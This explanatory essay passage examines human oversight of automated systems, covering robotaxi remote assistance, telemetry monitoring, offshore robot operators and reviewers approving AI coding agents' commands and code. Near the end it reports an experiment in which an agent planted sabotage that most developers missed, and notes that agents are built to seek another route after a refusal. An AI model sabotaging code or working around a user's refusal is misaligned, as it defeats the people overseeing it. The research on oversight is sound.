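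If requests rise by half, to 64.5 an hour, the agent can still answer only 60. The backlog then grows by an average of 4.5 requests an hour, without limit, for as long as requests keep coming at that rate. In a real fleet of 43, the backlog would level off, because a car that is already waiting can't ask again. On the same assumptions, an average of about six cars would be stopped at any moment, possibly in traffic.

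### Pooling helps until everyone calls at once

Companies let any free agent take the next request instead of assigning 43 particular cars to each agent, and this shortens the waits. If two agents share 86 cars, the average wait falls from 2.5 minutes to about one. With ten agents and 430 cars it is about five seconds, and with 70 agents and 3,010 cars it is a small fraction of a second. Each agent is still busy 72 per cent of the time. The waits shrink because 70 agents are very unlikely to all be busy at once when the requests are unrelated.

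A large pool therefore makes a ratio of one to 43 much more reasonable than it first appears, but it doesn't add capacity. If requests rise by half across the whole fleet, 70 agents receive about 4,500 an hour but can answer only 4,200, so they fall behind by more than 300 an hour. They also get little warning, because the average wait is still only about ten seconds when they are busy 95 per cent of the time.

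Pooling also depends on the cars having unrelated problems. If a single cause makes 1,000 cars request help in the same minute, 70 agents can answer 70 requests a minute, but the other 2,000 cars still send about 33. That leaves time for 37 requests a minute from the backlog, which takes at least 27 minutes to clear. A shared cause like this is plausible because cars that run the same software in the same city are likely to need help in the same situations.

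### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm that this was the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. In some cases, the delayed answers added to congestion on already jammed streets.

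SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports in its account of a March 2, 2026 hearing that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at darkened intersections or in traffic lanes, and that the company eventually suspended the service. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's responses on its emergency services hotline, so police and firefighters who wanted a car moved had trouble reaching anyone.

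Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. This is plausible, because a rule that makes each car slightly safer by asking a person takes very little staff time when there are few cars. The number of people needed rises with the fleet, and a shortage can go unnoticed until most of the cars need confirmation on the same afternoon.

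Too few staff may not be the whole explanation. If Waymo had about as many agents in December as in February, and they had no other work, they could have answered a one-minute request for every one of those 7,000 crossings in 100 minutes. According to Waymo, only some of the crossings produced a request. So the requests must have arrived very close together, taken much longer than a minute, or been routed to agents inefficiently. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, speculated about inefficient routing in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, before Waymo published its account. He had seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and thought they could make delays spiral. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A car that waits long enough may get boxed in, and then a quick "yes" from an agent is not enough to get it moving.

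Smith suggested other possible causes, such as lost wireless connections and cars that rejected the advice they received. Any of these would leave cars standing in the road, so a robotaxi traffic jam doesn't by itself show that the remote staff were overwhelmed. Waymo's admission of the backlog is better evidence.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the agents. An agent who answers one request a minute while hundreds of cars wait is not being inattentive, and trying harder would have made little difference. Cummings, the drone researcher, now at George Mason University, said the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco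 Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars sent to human agents. It began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. By the March hearing it had also created a system for prioritizing problems. Fewer requests will shorten the queue, but they also remove a check that the company once considered worthwhile. Whether this is safer depends on how often the agents used to say no to them.

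A company could instead employ more people, but they would have less to do on ordinary days. If Waymo had enough agents to handle three times the usual number of requests, they would be busy at most a third of the time on an ordinary day, and long waits make it harder to stay attentive. A company can partly avoid this by training other employees to help in an emergency.

How much a delay matters depends on what the vehicle does while it waits. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, requires them to stay safe even if no one answers, for example by pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). If this works, a long queue only delays the company's lorries. The San Francisco cars often stopped where they were. Markey's office points out that a company relying on this kind of fallback assumes that the vehicle can get off the road without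 a person's guidance, which may be what it needed help with.

### A trial with heart monitors

Robotaxi companies have not published tests of how their staff perform when watching different numbers of cars. Hospitals have faced the same question for longer, and researchers have tested it. In cardiac telemetry, sensors send a patient's heart rhythm to a screen elsewhere in the hospital or in another building. A technician there watches many patients and calls a nurse if something looks wrong. According to a trial registration listed by Veeva, hospitals assign each technician between 16 and 72 patients.

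*Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial with 42 telemetry technicians and cardiac nurses. Each participant watched 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients in a four-hour simulation. The heart traces were recorded from real patients, except for one simulated trace that at some point showed ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. Participants also had to document events and phone in reports, as they would at work.

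The more patients people had, the longer they took to report the emergency. The researchers had set a goal of 20 seconds, and people with 48 patients missed it significantly more often than any other group. They also did worse on less critical events. This is unusually good evidence about workload, because the participants did this kind of work for a living and the researchers randomly assigned the number of patients each would have. But each group had only eight or nine people, and each person faced the fibrillation once, so the trial can't show that 40 patients are safe and 48 are not.

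Technicians in the Cleveland Clinic's central unit watch up to 48 patients each, with lead technicians on site to supervise them and help interpret rhythms, according to Cardiovascular Business. The clinic reports that over 13 months, the unit detected the problem and correctly notified staff in 79 per cent of the 979 emergencies in which the patient's heart rhythm or rate had changed within the previous hour. That may well be a good result for such a large unit, but it doesn't contradict the trial, because the clinic did not compare technicians who had different numbers of patients, and having a lead technician to consult changes the job.

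Losing that colleague can have serious consequences. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, describes a case in a monitoring room where two technicians normally watched about 120 patients. One had left the room. The other saw an abnormal rhythm that looked like a loose sensor, called the nurse and got no answer. The rules required another call after five minutes, but by then the technician was dealing with another patient's rhythm and forgot. The first patient went into ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat. In the queue example, a request waits until somebody answers it, but here the second call depended on one technician remembering it while watching about 120 patients.

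### Watching and answering are different jobs

Published ratios look easy to compare, but they describe different kinds of work.

| Who or what needs attention | Number per person | Date | What the person does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | About 43 | February 2026 | Answers the cars' requests | Waymo |
| Chinese robotaxis under an earlier rule | About 3 | Since loosened, as of 2026 | Acts as remote safety operator | Human Progress (2026) |
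| Drones in an experiment | 5, 10 or 15 | 2026 | Launches and reroutes them, and sometimes flies them | *FleetScape* |
| Cleveland Clinic heart patients | Up to 48 | 2014 to 2015 | Watches continuously and notifies staff | Cardiovascular Business |

Operators in Manila also look after up to 50 shop robots each. Other companies disclose less. Markey asked Aurora for any policy on the number of vehicles per remote assistant, and the company's reply gave no figure. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet, although it had published its worldwide totals two weeks earlier. Those totals are only a rough measure of workload. The 70 agents include the team that responds to collisions, so fewer than 70 answer ordinary requests, and some of the 3,000 cars will be charging or parked at any given time.

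The number of cars per Waymo agent is almost the same as the number of patients per Cleveland Clinic technician. But the agents don't passively monitor live video from the cars, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*. They wait for a car to request help, whereas the technician is responsible for all 48 patients all the time.

Fan-out is a reasonable guide to the agent's job, provided that someone also works out how long the queue will be. Continuous watching has a different limit. A monitor who needs one second to check each screen, and has to notice a failure within 20 seconds without an alarm, can watch at most 20 screens. With 48 screens, a failure that began just after a glance could go unseen for 48 seconds. If a car's mistake has to be caught within two seconds, the limit is two cars, and even that assumes perfect attention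 for the whole shift.

A technician can cope with 48 patients only because heart monitors sound alarms, so the job is partly watching and partly answering alarms. The alarms are often false, and AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, says that a clinician has to go to the bedside to check many of them. False alarms add to the queue just as real ones do. If designers make the alarms less sensitive, the queue gets shorter, but more real problems trigger no alarm.

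Human Progress, which reports the Chinese figure, argues that 70 agents for 3,000 cars shows that the software handles the vast majority of driving situations without asking for human input. At most 70 of the 3,000 cars can have an agent's attention at any moment, which rules out people secretly driving the cars. The ratio is weaker evidence that the cars rarely need help. If each request took a minute, 70 agents could answer up to 1.4 requests per car per hour. Waymo's 400,000 rides a week come to about 34 for every hour that an agent is on duty, so agents would have time for a one-minute request on every ride.

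The ratio also doesn't account for mistakes that the software fails to detect. Smith mentions that Waymo cars had failed to stop for school buses and that one had failed to detect a stowaway in its boot. A car doesn't send a request for help if its software hasn't detected a problem, so an agent who only answers requests has no chance to notice the failure, and it would make little sense to blame them for missing it. A company that wants people to catch such failures has to pay someone to watch the cars, and one person can't watch 43 at once.

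## Who does the monitoring, and on what terms?

Monitoring costs less where wages are low, and some companies hire their monitors abroad. In a Manila office, about 60 young men and women monitor robots that restock shelves in Japanese convenience stores. Rest of World reported on them in October 2025, and Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* reprints the opening of the story. Telexistence, a Tokyo startup, designs the robots and has put them in the back rooms of more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores since 2022. Astro Robotics, a Manila company, employs the monitors, who watch the robots day and night. When a robot drops a can, a monitor may put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to help recover it.

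### The Manila operators

The Manila operators, who each monitor up to 50 robots, earn roughly $250 to $315 a month, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*. In May 2022, Telexistence had advertised the same kind of work in Tokyo at a base wage of 1,450 yen an hour, then worth $11.41, and up to 1,800 yen between 10 pm and 5 am (SoraNews24, 2022). Applicants had to work nine-hour shifts at least four days a week, including weekends and holidays, and needed no IT skills beyond some familiarity with virtual reality. Assuming a 40-hour week, the Manila operators earn between $1.44 and $1.82 an hour, and the Tokyo base wage was six to eight times as high.

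The job is busier than most monitoring. An operator steps in about 50 times in an eight-hour shift, for up to five minutes each time, according to Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*. That is roughly once every ten minutes, and the interventions would fill more than half the shift if each took the full five minutes. Holistic News also reports that the robots work without help 96 per cent of the time. This can't be right if one person looks after 50 robots, because if each needed help 4 per cent of the time, they would keep two people busy full-time. The figure may instead be the share of attempts that succeed.

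A failure every ten minutes gives the operators plenty of practice, and they have the controls to fix it. The usual result of a mistake is a lost drink. So the job doesn't set them up to fail as a safety driver's may, and the complaints about it concern other things, such as the headset. Rowel Atienza, a professor of machine learning at the University of the Philippines, says that repeatedly putting one on can be exhausting because the wearer suddenly loses contact with the surroundings.

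Another complaint is the pay. Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center, a think tank in Manila, says technology firms are in a "race to the bottom" for cheap labour. Juan Paolo Villonco, who founded Astro Robotics, replies that hardly anyone in Japan wants to stack shelves and that those who do are expensive. Japan has also been cautious about immigration, and the robots let Filipinos do physical work there without emigrating. In Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023), Villonco said he hoped to bring many technology jobs to the Philippines. His company trains its staff to develop virtual-reality software and hopes they will move on to technical support, engineering and robotics research. It had just over 30 employees in 2023 and about twice as many in 2025.

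The job seems ordinary by local standards. It pays about the same as call-centre work, though it takes more technical skill than older outsourced work such as content moderation. Someone choosing between a call centre and monitoring robots might well prefer the robots, especially if the training leads to better jobs. But equal pay for more skilled work is weak evidence that people compete for these jobs. The number of applicants for each post, or how long people stay, would be better evidence.

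The operators are also helping to automate their own work. In June 2025, Telexistence announced that it was passing data from their interventions to Physical Intelligence, an AI company in San Francisco. It said the aim was to replace manual remote control with fully autonomous operation. Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, says that workers have gone from losing their job to the machine to "becoming the watcher of the machine", although he expects companies to still need people.

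The number of jobs might even grow for a while. FamilyMart plans to start installing the robots in all its Japanese stores in 2027 (Master Blaster, 2026, *FamilyMart's "physical AI" robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan*). If there were ten times as many robots and each needed help a fifth as often, the number of rescues would double. The remaining failures would be those the software had not learned to avoid, so the work would probably get harder, and nothing in the arrangement suggests that pay would rise too.

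### What Senator Markey found

Waymo also has remote assistants in the Philippines. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed this at a Senate hearing on February 4, 2026, when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked where they were. Peña did not have precise figures, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help* (2026). Markey had written to seven companies the day before, and his office published their answers in March. According to those answers, half of Waymo's agents worked overseas, and none of the other six companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox) used anyone abroad.

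Markey objected that agents abroad might not know American roads, might receive information late and might be more exposed to hackers. He also criticised companies for automating driving jobs while relying on lower-paid workers in other countries. A Waymo spokesman said hiring in the Philippines was part of the company's effort to expand globally.

The overseas agents need a driving licence where they live but not an American one. Markey's office found no similar policy at other companies, though Motional made exceptions only for a few people who could not get a licence because of a physical disability. Ethan Teicher, a Waymo spokesman, compared the arrangement to an international driving licence. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that agents learn local road rules and practise complex scenarios in simulation, and that experienced colleagues evaluate them. Waymo's *Advice, not control*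 (2026) adds that they undergo criminal background checks, drug tests and assessments of colour vision and spatial recognition.

An American licence is probably a poor test of what an agent needs to know. Waymo's two American centres are in Arizona and Michigan, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, and its cars also run in California and Texas. Passing a driving test in Michigan doesn't show that someone knows California's rules. The quality of Waymo's training therefore matters more than which country issued the licence, but outsiders have no results to judge it by.

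Signals take longer to reach the Philippines. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its overseas agents and 150 for those in the United States. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds and Nuro 200. Motional reported 300 from the vehicle to the agent and 80 in the other direction. The worst delays were 500 milliseconds at May Mobility and 333 at Zoox. Aurora and Tesla supplied no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

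The delays at Waymo's centres differ by a tenth of a second, in which a car going 25 miles an hour travels about a metre. That would matter to someone steering, but it matters much less to someone advising a car that has already stopped, who may take many seconds to understand the scene. Markey had asked for a more useful figure, the time from a vehicle's request until a human begins to respond. The published delays are far too short to include a person's response, so they leave out the kind of wait that blocked streets during the San Francisco blackout.

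The companies' refusal to disclose how often agents intervene is a bigger gap. Aurora executive Interiano replied only that the frequency varies and that the company is confident in its procedures. May Mobility replied that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and that companies count interventions differently, so comparisons could mislead. That is a weak reason to withhold the rate, because a company could publish its definition too, and even one company's rate over time would show how much work its agents have. Tesla's silence concerned Markey's office most, because Tesla lets its remote staff drive vehicles themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. Markey (2026) has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the whole industry's remote operations.

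Markey asked 14 questions, none of them about what the agents earn. Waymo's agents in the Philippines may not earn what Astro Robotics pays, since they do a different job for a different company.

The work can come with better conditions, as it does at Aurora. Its remote assistants are employees in Texas and Pennsylvania, eligible for an annual bonus, company shares and benefits. They need at least five years' driving history and a clean record, and some used to drive Aurora's lorries. Training includes coursework, shadowing and supervised practice. They must leave their desks during breaks, and the company limits personal phones and idle conversation in the room. But they also work 12-hour shifts, by day or by night, three or four days a week, and can still get tired at night whatever their pay and benefits.

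### Does low pay cause the failures?

Even highly trained and motivated monitors miss things, so low pay can't be the root of the problem, and companies can't fix it just by paying more. Airline pilots are well paid, highly trained and legally in command, yet the crew of Air France Flight 447 failed to recover from a stall. Radiologists and wartime radar observers also missed what they were looking for.

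Pay could still make monitoring better or worse, but there is little direct evidence either way. Mackworth, Parasuraman and the researchers who followed them varied the task and the machine but not the pay. The closest evidence comes from Olsen and Wood's robot experiment, in which people put in more effort for cash prizes than for a flat payment. That experiment tested how people were paid, not how much, so a higher salary paid regardless of attention might not have the same effect.

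Prizes are also hard to apply to a monitor who has nothing to catch in most months. Rewarding speed, which is easy to measure every day, would encourage monitors to approve things quickly, and rewarding few interruptions would make them hesitate to stop the machine. Aurora's performance measures cover its agents' efficiency, and whether these measures help or harm safety depends on what they count.

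Pay may matter more through its effect on turnover. Suppose each monitor meets one dangerous failure a year, at a random time. If everyone leaves after exactly a year and the company replaces them steadily, half the people on duty have never dealt with a dangerous failure. If everyone stays for ten years, only one in 20 has never dealt with one. Simulator training could narrow this difference, and no study has shown how much better the experienced group would perform. Still, a company that pays too little to keep its monitors loses the only practice with dangerous failures that the job itself provides.

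A monitor who notices a failure but has no authority to act on it will fail, however alert they are. The hospital technician saw the abnormal rhythm and called the nurse, but the call went unanswered. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that a person can oversee an AI system only if they know what it proposes to do and why, have time to consider it, and have a power to refuse that the system cannot override. They are writing mainly about software agents, but the same conditions apply to someone watching a vehicle.

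At Waymo, only the Event Response Team, which is based in the United States and handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped vehicle. An agent in the Philippines who sees a car blocking a fire engine can send the car advice, which its software may reject, or pass the problem to someone else. This limit makes sense because a remote driver depends on a data link that can lag or fail. Interiano also points out that if nobody at Aurora can steer a lorry remotely, a hacker can't either. Taking control away from remote staff may well make the vehicles safer, but the company should then hold those staff responsible for less.

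### Who can object

Status has a clearer effect on what happens before and after a failure than on attention during the shift. Before a failure, it affects who can object to the conditions. Aurora promises not to retaliate against employees who report fatigue or safety concerns, and says it tracks each concern until someone resolves it. May Mobility asks its agents before every shift whether they are rested and sober, and a manager also checks that they are fit to work. These rules are sensible, but a tired agent will answer honestly only if they can say "no" without losing a day's pay or being seen as difficult. Operators are also in a poor position to refuse a heavier workload, such as 60 robots instead of 50, if the employer can easily replace them.

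Well-paid monitors have an advantage here, but they may still be ignored, as was the operator who complained about the control room at Three Mile Island.

After an accident, status affects who can contest the blame. A year's pay at the top of the Manila range is $3,780, which would buy fewer than 13 hours of a lawyer's time at an assumed $300 an hour. Airbus, by contrast, was still contesting its responsibility for Flight 447 seventeen years after the crash. Somebody who can't pay for experts may have no way to show that the alarm was misleading or the workload too high, even if both are true. They may also have more reason to accept a settlement or a plea. They may still have been careless, but the outcome of a case is a less reliable guide to fault when only one side can afford to investigate.

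### Credit for the machine, blame for the person

Medsker and Virmani argue that monitors are treated unfairly even when nothing goes wrong. Many systems sold as autonomous depend on people who correct them. When a correction works, the customer sees a machine that did its job, and the company files the correction as training data, although it was also somebody's judgement that the machine had made a mistake. When a correction fails or comes too late, attention turns to the person. Medsker and Virmani add to Elish's account of the crumple zone that this same person has been correcting the machine's errors all along, while the machine got the credit for being reliable.

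They connect this with the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, the wrong of denying people credibility because of their social position. A monitor may know more than anyone about how the machine fails. If the company uses that knowledge only to adjust the software, the monitor has no say in whether the machine should run at all.

Good evidence supports the part about credit. Sims reports in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that Filipino workers oversaw most of the orders taken by Presto Automation's supposedly autonomous drive-through system, and that workers in India monitored shoppers for Amazon's Just Walk Out technology. Master Blaster's article about FamilyMart's plans describes a robot that works around the clock and never mentions the people in Manila. A commenter who had worked beside one of the robots came closer to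 mentioning them, writing that it "bugs out a lot" and that each time meant using an iPad or calling someone.

The press can also make the opposite mistake, crediting remote agents with driving that the software does. Sims's TechSpot article originally said that Waymo's cars switch control to remote drivers. TechSpot corrected this, but the mistake remains in the headline.

When a company calls a machine autonomous, it is making a claim about who did the work, and investors and regulators may rely on that claim. This goes further than taking credit for work that employees are paid to do, which companies do all the time. Customers praise a bakery without knowing who made the bread, but the bakery doesn't claim to make it without workers.

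The claim about blame is harder to establish from these jobs, since a dropped can doesn't lead to an inquiry. Aurora's record-keeping shows how monitoring work could expose someone to blame. The company records every remote assistance session under the agent's user ID and uses the recordings to improve its product. If there is a crash during a session, its safety staff analyse it. A recording can therefore help improve the software without anyone outside the company learning the agent's name, but it can also identify the agent as the person on duty. Aurora says it investigates how human errors occurred and may change its tools or procedures as a result. If it does this consistently, agents have less to fear from the recordings.

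How much credit robotaxi agents deserve for the cars' safety record depends largely on how often they change what a car does, which the companies won't disclose. If they rarely do, nearly all the credit belongs to the software. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles can drive safely without remote help. A company that makes this claim to credit its software would be inconsistent if it said after a crash that everything depended on the agent.

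## Are people who approve AI decisions in the same position?

A reviewer of AI decisions has two advantages over someone monitoring an automated vehicle. Each decision arrives separately and requires a response, so the reviewer doesn't have to notice that something is happening. The system also usually waits for that response. Someone reviewing an insurance claim can take a break and return to it, whereas a safety driver who looks away for five seconds may hit somebody.

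In other ways the reviewer's job is harder. Many reviewers have a target for how many cases they get through, so they may have no more time per decision than a driver does. The errors are also harder to recognise, because a wrongly denied claim or a faulty piece of code often looks like a correct one. As Bainbridge's objection implies, reviewers may only be able to tell them apart by redoing the machine's work.

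### Insurance claims and mammograms

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, were signing denials of claims in batches. Software picked out the claims in which the treatment didn't match what the company accepted for that diagnosis. Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine tests.

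Cigna's doctors were trained to judge whether a patient had an unusual reason for needing the test, but in 1.2 seconds they couldn't even open the patient's file. Since January 2025, California law has required a licensed clinician, not AI alone, to decide whether care is medically necessary. But Cigna's denials already had a doctor's signature, so requiring a human decision changes little unless the human reads the file.

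Reviewers who can see the evidence can still be misled by a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent.

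These radiologists could have checked the suggestion against the image. They seem to have looked and then doubted their own judgement. Automation complacency, in which people stop looking, doesn't explain the result well, because rating the image was their whole task. It is reasonable to defer somewhat to a system that has just been right ten times in a row, and a radiologist who is unsure may do better by following it. But unless the images with wrong suggestions were much harder, the least experienced radiologists got many ratings wrong that they would have got right alone.

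### Approving an agent's commands

The most recent figures come from software development. AI coding agents write software and also act on the developer's computer, for example by running commands or deleting files. Many ask permission first. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes the result as approval fatigue, meaning that people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

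Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't show that they have stopped reading the requests, because nearly all of them are probably harmless, and someone who read every one carefully might approve even more.

A better test is to plant an error and see who catches it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

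Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most permission requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may partly reflect that people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. Fatigue can't explain why testers missed five out of six dangerous commands near the start. They had no particular reason to expect one, and experiments on rare targets suggest that this matters a great deal.

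In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players had to approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. They knew to expect threats, which made up about a third of the commands, and on average they caught about two thirds of the threats. Anthropic's testers caught about a seventh. The comparison is rough, because the game wasn't a controlled study and its commands differed from Anthropic's.

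Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. They can judge a plan because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and they know what they wanted. But a command may reveal very little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision. For instance, an agent might ask to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

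How much a reviewer could have checked depends on the request. If the command plainly deletes somebody's files, the reviewer only has to read it. If it runs a script, the reviewer has to open and understand the script, and do so again if the agent later edits it. A reviewer who did this hundreds of times a day would get little benefit from using an agent.

Many developers who review code carefully also approve some of an agent's actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked about seven types of action, such as reading passwords or using the internet, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61 per cent, and the difference between them and the other developers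 was not statistically significant.

Developers who knew about the danger didn't report being more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Heavy users of agents may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure someone reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These figures are self-reported, and people may well understate how often they approve requests without reading them.

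Developers who inspected diffs, which show which lines of code have changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Perhaps these developers are more careful in general, but a diff also gives people something specific to check.

Even a user who refuses a command may not stop what they object to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that designers build agents to look for another route after a refusal, which is useful if the user objected only to that command, but not if they objected to the agent's goal. The same study suggests that people who keep approving may be tired or in a hurry to finish, so a company shouldn't take a long record of approvals as evidence that they trust the agent.

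### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Reviewing finished code should be easier than approving commands, because the reviewer can see all of it and nothing happens until they agree. In most software teams, a developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before the team merges it into the product. If the change causes trouble, someone can undo it with another change, called a revert.

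*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

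The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while AI tools reviewed about 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent.

The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a good change may need no comment. But if reviewers had been reading twice as much code with the same care, they should have found more to say, unless the code had become much better.

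The merge rate fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell a little. Developers were not especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If reviewers had been catching a lot of seriously broken code that was now getting through, reverts would probably have gone up.

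But flat revert rates don't show that the reviewers were still doing their job. The revert rate depends on how many faulty changes people submit, how many of those the reviewers miss, and how many of the missed ones somebody notices and undoes. Suppose ten in every 100 changes are faulty and reviewers catch five. The AI tools then improve so that only six in 100 are faulty, but reviewers catch just one. Five faulty changes get through in both cases, so the revert rate is the same, although reviewers have gone from catching half the faults to catching a sixth. The automated reviewers may also be catching many of the faults that people used to catch.

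He and colleagues give other reasons for caution. Revert rates miss defects that nobody has found yet, as well as code that works but will be hard to maintain. Teams also often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. And when the volume of changes has tripled, a flat revert rate can still mean about three times as many faulty changes in the product.

Planting faults is a more direct way to test reviewers. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that an agent had put into their code. When a monitoring system explicitly warned them, 56 per cent still accepted the malicious code. The sabotage was designed to deceive them, so they would probably do better at catching unintentional mistakes.

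Other data show that reviewers at He's company are not unusual and that AI isn't the only cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 per cent of those with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that it had more to do with who submitted the code than with how they wrote it. Among people who now run fleets of agents, the review rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and it later fell below 30 per cent.

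*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, 79 per cent of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), by contrast, finds that pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments on average than human ones, and interprets this as a sign that reviewers engage more with agents' work. At He's company too, AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than the same author's other changes of similar size in the same month. These findings are compatible, because reviewers may look more closely at the AI-written changes they review while reviewing a smaller share of all changes.

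### One person, several agents

Developers often start a second agent while they wait for the first. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who did this regularly, most commonly with three agents at once. The people most reliably missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. Some returned to an agent to find it had been waiting for an answer all along. Cummings and Mitchell's participants had also left drones waiting. A waiting coding agent only wastes time, though, and the more serious risk is an agent that makes a mistake and keeps working.

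Reading speed limits how many agents one person can properly review. According to figures that Long and colleagues cite, an agent writes 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Taking the middle of each range, one minute of an agent's work takes a person nearly six minutes to read. If the agent waits in the meantime, the fan-out formula gives:

fan-out = (1 + 5.7) / 5.7 ≈ 1.2

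Someone who intends to read everything can therefore keep only one agent busy. Agents spend part of their time running tests, which would raise the number of agents one person can supervise, but understanding code takes longer than reading it, which would lower it. A developer with three busy agents is almost certainly approving work they haven't read.

Better software can help people keep up. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and highlights those that need attention. Sixteen developers tried coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they finished 63 per cent more tasks per minute and, at their busiest, ran about one more agent at the same time. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong. The tasks lasted 20 minutes and didn't require anyone to review code, so the study provides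 little evidence of how many errors people would catch.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports another experiment, in which a new interface made people faster at finding agents' errors and more confident in their judgements, but not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could make reviewers worse, since confident people have less reason to check again.

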